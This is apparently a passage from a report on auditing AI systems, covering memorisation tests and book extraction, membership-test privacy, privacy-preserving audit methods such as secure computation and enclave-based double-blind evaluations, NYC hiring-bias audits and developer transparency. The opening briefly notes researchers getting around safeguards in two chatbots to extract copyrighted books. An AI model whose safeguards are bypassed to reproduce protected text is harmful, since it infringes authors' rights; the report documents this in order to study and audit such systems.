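- 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 70.3% from Grok 3
- 4.0% from GPT-4.1

The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two models. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of three other books, including *1984*. These were the most successful cases, and most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. For one of the 13 books, the researchers recovered nothing from any model. The settings differed between models, so the figures don't show which one memorised most.

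As a check, the researchers also tried to recover text from a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and got nothing. One book is a small control group, but a model is unlikely to reproduce passages of 100 words or more by chance.

Shorter matches are less convincing, because a model can sometimes predict a few words it has never seen together. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2, on the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written later. The model continued 7.5% of the training passages correctly for 10 tokens, but the later passages put the false positive rate at 1.8%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one later passage that the model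 continued correctly turned out to contain text from the training data.

Cooper and colleagues want anyone who claims that a model has memorised a text to run the same procedure on training texts and similar unseen ones, and compare the results. For a single book, the comparison can be a newer book by the same author. The auditor has to remove any quotations from older texts first, since the model may have memorised those.

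Failing to extract a text doesn't show that it was absent from the training data, because the model may not have memorised it, or may have memorised it too weakly to output it. In Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They could detect the rest because they had the model's token probabilities, so an auditor who sees only text would miss most of what the model memorised.

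Extraction also can't show which copy of a work the provider used. The model may have learned a famous passage from a bought book, a pirated file or a fan's website.

### What the tests reveal about people

A method that reliably shows that a record was in the training data also reveals this about the person the record describes. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on letters from an addiction clinic, and an employer has a copy of a letter from an employee's doctor that mentions only tiredness. If a test shows that the letter was in the training data, the employer learns that the employee was a patient at the clinic.

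The medical results in the table make this a realistic concern. Fine-tuned models often learn from small, specialised collections, which leave the strongest traces and are the ones where membership reveals most about a person. By contrast, finding that a public blog post was in a general web dataset reveals little about its author, because such datasets include much of the web.

Protecting people in the training data makes these audits harder. From the definition of differential privacy, if a test on a single record has a false alarm rate of F, the share of training records that it catches can't exceed

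e^ε × F + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and negligible δ, a membership test with a false positive rate (F) of 1% correctly identifies at most about 2.7% of training records. This protection also prevents an auditor from confirming that any one person's data was included. Tests on a large collection may still work, because the guarantee weakens as more records are tested together.

Rossi and colleagues, and Niu, Ge and Huang, acknowledge that others could misuse their methods and recommend restricting them to controlled or authorised settings. Such restrictions are hard to enforce when anyone with an ordinary account can run the test. Auditors can at least limit their own work to cases where the findings would not expose anyone against their will.

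The clearest case is a test on one's own data. A patient may want to know whether a company trained a model on her letters, and an author may ask the same about a manuscript. If an organisation runs the test for the patient, it should confirm that she is the person in the record and give the result only to her. As with donated chat histories, her consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the record.

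Testing a closed model can also expose the record, because the auditor has to send the text to the provider, which may keep it. The repeated-query method sends parts of the text about 30 times for every word. If the text is a confidential letter, the patient might lose more privacy through the test than she would regain from the answer. Before testing, an auditor should get the provider to agree not to store the queries or train on them.

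*Planted records* avoid most of these problems. The owner of a website or database inserts an invented record or a random string before a provider collects the data, and keeps a list of alternatives they could have used. Later, the owner ranks the planted text against the alternatives, as with natural identifiers. The result shows whether the provider used the data and reveals nothing about a real person. However, the owner has to plant the text before training, and the provider's software may filter out strings that look meaningless.

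Tests on published books, news articles and code are usually acceptable too, because their authors chose to make them public. Personal posts need more care. Someone who wrote about an illness on a forum may have since deleted the post, and an auditor who extracts it from a model would be publishing it again. Auditors can tell the provider about any personal details they find and report how many there were, without printing them. Ahmed and colleagues took a similar approach to copyrighted books, notifying the four companies, waiting 90 days and withholding the long passages they recovered.

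When an audit has to use other people's private records, testing the whole collection is more accurate and less intrusive than testing each record. A hospital that suspects a company of using its files could publish one finding about all of them without producing a list of patients.

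## Letting auditors compute on data they never receive

To find out whether a provider trained a model on its patients' letters, a hospital may have to send the provider those letters. If the test is run elsewhere, the provider may have to hand over its model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private.

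They define it with sets. Let I_M be everything the model's owner (the provider) knows, and I_E everything the evaluator (the auditor) knows. P_M is the part of I_M that the provider wants to keep from the auditor, and R_E is the part of I_M that the auditor needs. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The first condition holds if, for example, the auditor needs training data that the provider treats as secret. The second can hold even though a provider seldom needs to read the test questions. The provider may want to check that the auditor is keeping to agreed limits, and this check can reveal the questions.

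Auditors have good reason to hide their tests from the companies they audit. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the conditions of the US emissions test. Bucknall and colleagues suspect this would have been harder if the company had known less about the procedure. They argue that current practice protects providers much better than auditors, who usually send their questions through the provider's interface and have to trust the provider's promise not to store them.

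The definition leaves out the people in the data. If a hiring vendor is willing to give an auditor its applicants' files, those files are not in P_M, so by this definition there is no privacy problem, even if the applicants strongly object. A technique that satisfies both the vendor and the auditor may therefore do nothing to protect the applicants.

Four techniques let an auditor get an answer without receiving the data or model behind it.

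| Technique | What stays hidden | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote execution | The data, from the auditor | The data's owner, to run the approved code on the real data |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each contributor's data, from everyone else | The organisations doing the calculation, not to combine what they hold |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model or data, from the auditor | The mathematics and software behind the proof |
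| Trusted hardware | The model, from the auditor, and the test, from the provider | The chip makers, the cloud company and the code on the chip |

### Sending the code to the data

US government statisticians have long used a manual form of remote execution. A vetted researcher visits a secure data centre, writes an analysis and leaves without the results, which staff send on after a review. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes an online version that uses PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

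1. The owner loads the real data onto its own server, along with mock data, which is invented but has the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the mock data and uses it to write and test the audit code.
3. The owner reads the code and approves it or asks for changes.
4. The owner's server runs the approved code on the real data.
5. The auditor receives the answer and nothing else.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried this with OpenMined on a private set of more than 200,000 training documents. The auditor wanted to know whether the documents covered three biological agents, chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Most of the set was ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a collection rich in material about the agents. The audit code scored each document by how often it used the search terms, giving more weight to those that were rare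 across the set. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents that the code flagged and released only a summary.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

This was enough to answer yes or no, which was the aim, but not to count documents. The two percentages for RSV mean that the search flagged more than five times as many documents as were relevant. The researchers could work this out because they knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a real provider's data wouldn't know, and couldn't read the flagged documents to find out, so EleutherAI advises auditors to measure how well their code works on other data first.

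The technique has also worked on much larger datasets. In 2023 the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, technology companies and civil society groups against extremist content online, used PySyft to let outsiders examine recommendation systems. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the pilot at the video platform Dailymotion as the first of its kind on social media. Four external researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn and received results, according to the UK government's case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. The OpenDP project, whose differential privacy software protected the results, reports that LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows recording what its system had shown to users.

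Remote execution needs little extra computing power, but someone on the owner's staff has to read every program. This review protects data subjects as well as trade secrets. A program that supposedly calculates an average could filter the data down to one employee, or hide that employee's record in the last digits of a harmless-looking figure.

The auditor gets much less protection. The owner sees the auditor's code and so learns what the test is. If the owner also sees the result first, as EleutherAI did, it could refuse to release an unfavourable one. An auditor can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to publish a list of the queries the owner refused or whose results it withheld.

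For employers in the EU, remote execution may also solve a legal problem. Article 4a of the AI Act lets them use sensitive data to correct bias only if no other party gets access to it. An auditor who receives only totals that can't be traced to individuals has arguably not had access to the data.

### Pooling pay data under encryption

Remote execution works best when one organisation has all the data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a body set up by the city, wanted to measure the gender pay gap, but the data was spread across more than a hundred employers, none of which wanted to show its payroll to anyone. At first the council couldn't find anyone willing to hold the raw figures, because of the legal risk. Boston University offered secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another.

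The university's method is simple enough to do by hand. Each employer adds a huge random number to its pay total, then sends the disguised total to the university and the random number to a separate organisation. Suppose three employers pay their female staff $4 million, $7 million and $2 million.

| | Real total ($m) | Random number ($m) | Disguised total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 4 | 812 | 816 |
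| Employer 2 | 7 | 355 | 362 |
| Employer 3 | 2 | 640 | 642 |
| Sum | 13 | 1,807 | 1,820 |

The university knows only the last column, and the other organisation knows only the random numbers. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the true total of $13 million, and neither side learns what any single employer pays. Dividing that total by the number of women, added up in the same way, gives their average pay.

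The 2017 study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues. For every dollar that white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was wider than federal statisticians had estimated.

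The most recent study used 125,000 records from 101 organisations. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gender gap fell from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, while the racial gap grew from 27 to 31 cents. Part of the narrowing in the gender gap came from a fall in men's pay, and the data don't show why men's pay fell. Participation is voluntary, and an analyst with only pooled totals can't easily check whether a few high-paying employers dropped out. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, the state, which requires employers with at least 100 staff to report pay data, has also chosen the university to build a similar statewide system.

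Adding up the numbers takes little computing power. The main burden was time, according to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024). The project took two years to launch, largely because employers had to be persuaded and needed software that ran in a web browser. Each session lasts about two weeks, and the council can't add questions once a session has started.

Privacy depends on the university and the council not combining what they hold. Himmelsbach and colleagues think the two are unlikely to collude, since both would risk lawsuits and their reputations. Mistakes are a more practical concern, because nobody can check the inputs for implausible figures. Employers can correct and resubmit their own data during a session, but Lapets and colleagues warn that an unnoticed error permanently affects the result. In a related project on companies' spending, one participant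 caused an error by entering a figure above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion.

The Boston study measured pay, not an AI system, but an auditor could use its method to collect selection rates from employers that use the same hiring software. However, the method produces pooled totals, and pooling hid much of the adverse impact at pymetrics's clients. To avoid this, each employer could test its own positions and submit the number it tested and the number that had adverse impact. The auditor could then learn from the encrypted sums how common adverse impact was without identifying any employer, but would still depend on every employer to test honestly.

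### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In an audit, the statement could be that a secret model produced certain outputs. Suppose a regulator wants to test a hiring model on 500 invented profiles, 400 from group A and 100 from group B:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. It reveals nothing about them, but the provider can't later substitute a different model without detection.
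2. The regulator sends the 500 profiles.
3. The provider runs the model and reports that it recommended 240 people from group A and 45 from group B.
4. The provider's software rewrites the whole calculation as a long list of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy all of them.
5. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment and calculates the impact ratio, 0.75.

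The regulator never sees the weights, and the provider can't change a few answers to pass, which it could do in an ordinary black-box test. If the provider holds real applicants' records, it can commit to those too and prove the selection rates without revealing any applicant's file.

However, the provider sees the profiles. Bucknall and colleagues criticize two 2024 proposals for such audits, by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, for assuming that the provider can see the entire audit. The provider can't lie about its model's answers, but because it sees the profiles, it could train a model to do well on the test before committing to that model. To prevent this, the regulator should send the profiles only after the provider has published its commitment.

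Computing power is the other obstacle. The proof has to account for every multiplication in the model, so producing it takes far more work than running the model. A hiring model that scores applicants on a few dozen numbers is a much easier case than a large language model, which performs billions of multiplications for each word.

### Running the test inside a sealed chip

Trusted hardware can give a similar assurance about what a computer ran, with much less computation. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This check, called attestation, lets two parties who distrust each other confirm which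 program will handle their data before they send it.

In 2026 Google DeepMind used an enclave to let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced the pilot in August. One auditor was AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and the other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, describe the procedure:

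1. One party starts an enclave, in this case on a Google Cloud machine with an NVIDIA H100 chip.
2. Both parties request the signed fingerprint and check that the enclave is running the expected software.
3. The provider sends in its model, and the auditor its test questions, over encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, with trade secrets blacked out. Software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
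5. After both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them.

AVERI's questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, among other dangers. AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff judged them. The pilot is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe, because the technical report gives no scores.

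Step 4 didn't go fully to plan. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace with public equivalents, so the parties couldn't inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here Google ran the cloud and also owned the model, so the assurance that it couldn't see the questions rested partly on trust in Google. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would make that assurance more convincing.

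Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a greater burden. The pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The team has not yet tried running a model across many chips, as the largest current models require. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on AI evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

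Enclaves can have security flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud, cites several attacks, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. Attestation helps because it identifies the version in use, so the parties can refuse one with a known flaw.

The main benefit for data subjects is that the provider doesn't see the test inputs. An auditor could run real applicants' files through a hiring model, or a hospital could test a model on its letters, without showing them to the provider. The auditor or hospital still holds the originals and has to protect them.

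### What the answer can still reveal

These techniques protect the inputs of a calculation, but the answer can reveal an input even if the encryption works perfectly. Comparing two totals computed on encrypted data can expose someone who left between the two calculations, just as comparing two published reports did in the earlier disability example.

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, took the Boston study as their model and measured how much a published average reveals about one contributor. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where losing one bit is like halving the range of possible values. If salaries follow a bell curve and n other people contribute honestly, publishing the average reduces an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary by

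½ × log₂(1 + 1/n) bits

That is 0.13 bits with five others and 0.03 bits with 24. For a more realistic spread of salaries, Baccarini and colleagues found that the loss was below 5% of the attacker's initial uncertainty with five others and about 1% with 24. Anyone who conspires with the attacker doesn't count towards the five or the 24, because the attacker can subtract their salaries from the total.

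Repeating the calculation reveals more about a person, and how much more depends on who takes part. With ten other contributors, a second calculation that replaced half of them revealed about 31% as much about her as the first had, whether or not she took part again. If she left and 60% of the others stayed, it revealed 52% as much, and if all the others stayed, it revealed her salary exactly. To stay within the same limits over two calculations, Baccarini and colleagues recommend at least 8 honest contributors for the 5% limit and 34 for the 1% limit, instead of the 6 and 25 for one calculation.

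These figures are averages over many possible salaries, so they understate the risk to someone with unusual pay. If a chief executive earns twenty times as much as anyone else, the total mostly reflects that salary. In a study like Boston's, if an employer has only one Hispanic woman who is a manager, its total for that job category may be her pay alone. Requiring a minimum number of employers in the whole study wouldn't protect her if only one other employer had anyone in that category.

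An audit using these techniques therefore still needs minimum group sizes or added noise, so the LinkedIn project combined remote execution with differential privacy.

### Whether the model and data are the real ones

A provider could pass an encrypted audit with one model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that providers may have a commercial reason to do so, because the version that does best on safety tests may not be the one customers like best. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the committed model gave the reported answers. Attestation identifies the software in an enclave, but doesn't by itself show that the weights sent into it are the ones the public service uses.

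As a first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing about how it works. Later, cryptographic methods might prove that the tested and released versions match. For a hiring model, the provider could attach a proof to each real decision, or to a random sample, showing that it came from the committed model. An auditor using an enclave could send some non-secret questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This works only if the model gives the same answer each time, or if the auditor repeats the questions often enough to compare the patterns of answers.

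False data is harder to detect, because cryptography can prove that a record hasn't changed since the owner committed to it, but not that it was true. EleutherAI and OpenMined left for future work the problem of proving that an owner had used the promised data. In the Boston study, an employer could have entered any total, although it had little to gain from lying because no one would see its figures.

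An employer under investigation has more reason to cheat, but its staff know what their own records should contain. It could commit to its dataset in a way that lets each employee check her own entry without seeing anyone else's. Suppose the employer has falsified or left out 5% of the records, and the auditor asks 60 randomly chosen employees to check theirs. The chance that at least one finds a problem is

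1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The auditor should choose the employees from a list that the employer doesn't control, such as a union's, since the employer could leave off people whose records it had removed. The employer also shouldn't learn who reported an error. This check covers only what employees can verify, such as their job title, start date or race. They may have no way of knowing what score the software gave them.

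## Using public documents in place of access

An auditor who can't query a system or compute on its data can still read what the provider publishes about it. Reading it requires no permission and usually doesn't expose anyone's records, and one document can serve every customer, journalist and regulator. But unless a law dictates the contents, the provider decides what to include, and outsiders often can't tell whether the contents are true.

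### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet, like those that list the operating limits of electronic components. The dataset's creators would answer standard questions, such as why they made it, how they collected the data and which uses they advise against. Some questions concern privacy, including whether anyone could identify people from the data and whether those people had consented.

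A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a trained model is for and how well it works. They wanted developers to report results separately for groups such as men and women, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Large AI companies now also publish system cards with major releases. These describe the whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and report the company's own safety tests. They can run to more than 100 pages.

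Both proposals assumed that developers wanted to inform their users. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it. A provider under suspicion has other motives, so lawmakers have since required some kinds of disclosure.

| Document | What it can settle | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Which sources the creators acknowledge, and whether they report personal data | Whether the list is complete |
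| Model or system card | Which tests the provider reports, and which uses it warns against | Which results it left out |
| Training summary | The main kinds of training data | Whether the provider used a particular text or record |
| Published bias audit | Selection rates in the data that the auditor received | Often, how one employer's applicants fared |
| Source code | Which rules exist in the published version | Whether the provider runs that version, and with what settings |

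### Training summaries in Europe and California

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template has three parts:

1. The provider identifies the model and gives the amount of training data in broad ranges. One of the ranges for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
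2. It lists its sources. These include large public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, data from its own users, and synthetic data.
3. It describes how it respected copyright owners who had opted out, and how it removed illegal content.

For scraped websites, the provider has to name the 10% of domains from which it took the most content. Smaller companies can name fewer. A provider that scraped a million domains would name 100,000. A national newspaper could probably find out from the list whether the provider had scraped its site, but not which articles it used. Someone who wrote about her illness on a small blog probably couldn't find out whether the blog had been scraped at all.

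California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law lists twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The law doesn't define how detailed the summary has to be, and it sets no penalty of its own.

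Chatbot users can learn useful things from either document, such as whether the provider trained on their conversations, but a person cannot learn from either one whether her own records were in the data. If a California developer states that its data include personal information, it could mean phone numbers on company websites or leaked medical files.

### Who publishes a bias audit in New York

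New York City's Local Law 144 requires more precise information. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from DCWP, the department that enforces the law, an employer must publish the date of its latest bias audit, the source of the data, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. It must also publish the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although the usual discrimination laws still apply.

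In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began in July 2023. They found only 18 audits (5% of employers) and 13 notices telling applicants about the software (3%).

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, the software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things. Two employers could use the same product, but only one might need an audit, because it gives the product's scores more weight than any other factor. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided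 that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it prevented them from counting the employers that should have complied.

Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, although the law leaves unclear whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. A discrimination case can cost much more. If publishing a bad result raised an employer's risk of losing a $10 million case by more than about 5.5 percentage points, not publishing would be cheaper even if the employer were certain to pay the maximum fine.

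Few employers had reason to expect a fine. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city also asks people who complain to name the software, which an applicant may not know if the employer has published nothing.

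The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their software where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. These changes could lead to more published audits. But the employer's discretion comes from the definition in the city's rules, so investigators will still have to find out how much weight each employer gives a score.

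### What a reader can check in one table

The table below uses invented figures in the city's format, without the breakdown by sex. Suppose a retailer posts it with a note that the data came from several employers and that the race of another 600 applicants was unknown.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 172 | 43% | 0.86 |
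| Hispanic | 300 | 141 | 47% | 0.94 |
| Asian | 280 | 126 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Pacific Islander | 20 | 6 | 30% | Not calculated |

A reader can check the arithmetic by recalculating the rates and ratios from the counts. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Some tables gave selection rates that didn't match their own counts, and 54% of the audits had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition.

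Because the retailer published counts as well as ratios, a reader can also calculate the impact ratio the auditor left out and check whether chance could explain the differences between groups. The city allows auditors to omit the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Here the missing ratio is 30/50 = 0.60, well below the four-fifths line, but the group has only 20 applicants and z is 1.77, so chance could explain the difference. For Black applicants the ratio is above 0.8, but z is 2.37, so the gap is probably real.

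#### The missing applicants

The 600 applicants of unknown race are a bigger problem. To show how much they could change the results, Gerchick and colleagues calculate limits on each group's selection rate by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to it. If x is the number missing,

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

For Black applicants, the limits are 172/1,000 (17%) and 772/1,000 (77%). If the highest rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.34 to 1.54. In the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8 on this assumption.

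The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they have the same racial mix as the others, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%. In the invented table, 120 of the 600 missing applicants would then be Black, and the true ratio would be below 0.8 if the software had selected fewer than 36 (30%) of them. A reader can't rule this out, but it would mean that Black applicants who didn't state their race were selected at a much lower rate than those who did.

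#### Whose applicants they were

The reader also can't tell how the retailer's own applicants fared. An employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributed some of its own or is using the software for the first time, and the other employers may have been filling quite different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found that pooled ratios above 0.8 at pymetrics hid adverse impact in many individual positions. In New York, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits they examined.

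Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The city allows this when an employer has too little data, and it sets no requirements for the test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results were no evidence about the software. The city also bars auditors from inferring race from names and addresses. This protects applicants from guesses about their race, but an employer that has never asked about race may have to use test data or other employers' records.

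When software scores applicants, the city counts an applicant as successful if their score is above the median for everyone in the data. This can hide a disparity when employers interview only the highest-scoring candidates. Two groups could have equal shares above the median even if nearly everyone in the top tenth came from one of them.

Cen and Alur point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors may therefore produce identical tables after doing very different work.

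Even so, 53% of the published audits contain at least one unfavourable result, meaning an impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of the ratios were above that line, because each audit has many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low at random and each audit had 15 of them, 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

### How much AI developers disclose

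*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on developers of general-purpose AI. This third edition of the index scores each company on 100 disclosures, from the sources of its training data to how people use its models.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
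| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, and Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's by between 2 and 6 each. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without this information, a high test score on a model card is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the answers during training.

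The average fell partly because the index changed. The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not.

Scores rose in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what they had already published. On average, each company made new information public on about 17 of the 100 points, so some information had stayed secret because nobody had asked for it. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand more information than consumers do.

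The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their disclosures are accurate. A company can earn a point by explaining where its data came from, even though the researchers can't inspect the data. Companies that release their models' weights don't necessarily disclose much else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights but averaged only 30.

### Where X's published code runs out

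Source code seems harder to embellish than a summary. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone interested would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) reported how much an outsider could learn from the version X released in September 2025.

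Because the release has about 615,000 lines, they worked backwards from the finished timeline:

1. List the components that X describes as important or recently changed.
2. Start from the code that assembles the timeline and find where it uses each one.
3. Discard any code that the current timeline never calls.
4. Trace each remaining component's inputs back to their origin.
5. Record every place where the code depends on something X didn't publish.

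They found 13 of these dead ends. Three of them prevent an auditor from answering basic questions about how X ranks and removes posts.

| Missing part | What the code shows | What an auditor can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | It predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and its inputs include whether the author has a paid blue checkmark | Whether paying raises a post's score |
| Weights | Thirty weights combine the predictions, and all are set to zero in the release | Which kinds of engagement X rewards |
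| Definitions of labels from Grok, X's language model | Filters can remove posts that Grok labels as spam, violent or adult | What counts as spam, and how often Grok is wrong |

Weights can matter a lot, as they did with Facebook's emoji reactions, but X's code contains the formula without the weights. The code does include some default numbers, but X can override them. For example, a reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of its score, unless X has changed the defaults.

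The code does settle some questions. It drops posts more than 48 hours old before scoring them. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of posts from accounts with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, which is direct evidence that paying increased reach. Those multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 code, but the release still contains other abandoned code, with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. An auditor who skipped the third step could accuse X of doing something it had stopped doing.

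Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this release has had only two substantial updates since. X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

The list of questions they could not answer is most useful for deciding what data to request. For example, a researcher could ask X for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark input on and off, rather than asking whether it favours paying users. Vetted researchers could make such requests under the EU's Digital Services Act, which does not mention source code but does not exclude it either.

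### Records in court

Documents can settle some questions better than any test of a model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the company's use of their books. Ertan and colleagues note that the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the books was lawful, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

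The case turned on how Anthropic had acquired its copies. The model's outputs couldn't have answered that, but purchase records and download logs can.

The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained these internal records through the lawsuit, not from documents Anthropic had chosen to publish, and courts can punish parties that lie or destroy evidence. *Bartz* is therefore strong evidence that a company's records are valuable, but much weaker evidence that a voluntary summary would be. Nobody can demand records that don't exist, so a law requiring providers to keep an inventory of their training data could help a later court even if the public never sees it.

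### Checking a document against other evidence

An auditor can compare what a provider has published with how its system behaves. If a company states that it didn't train on a certain website, long passages in the model's outputs that are found only on that site would cast serious doubt on the statement. Finding no such passages would not confirm it.

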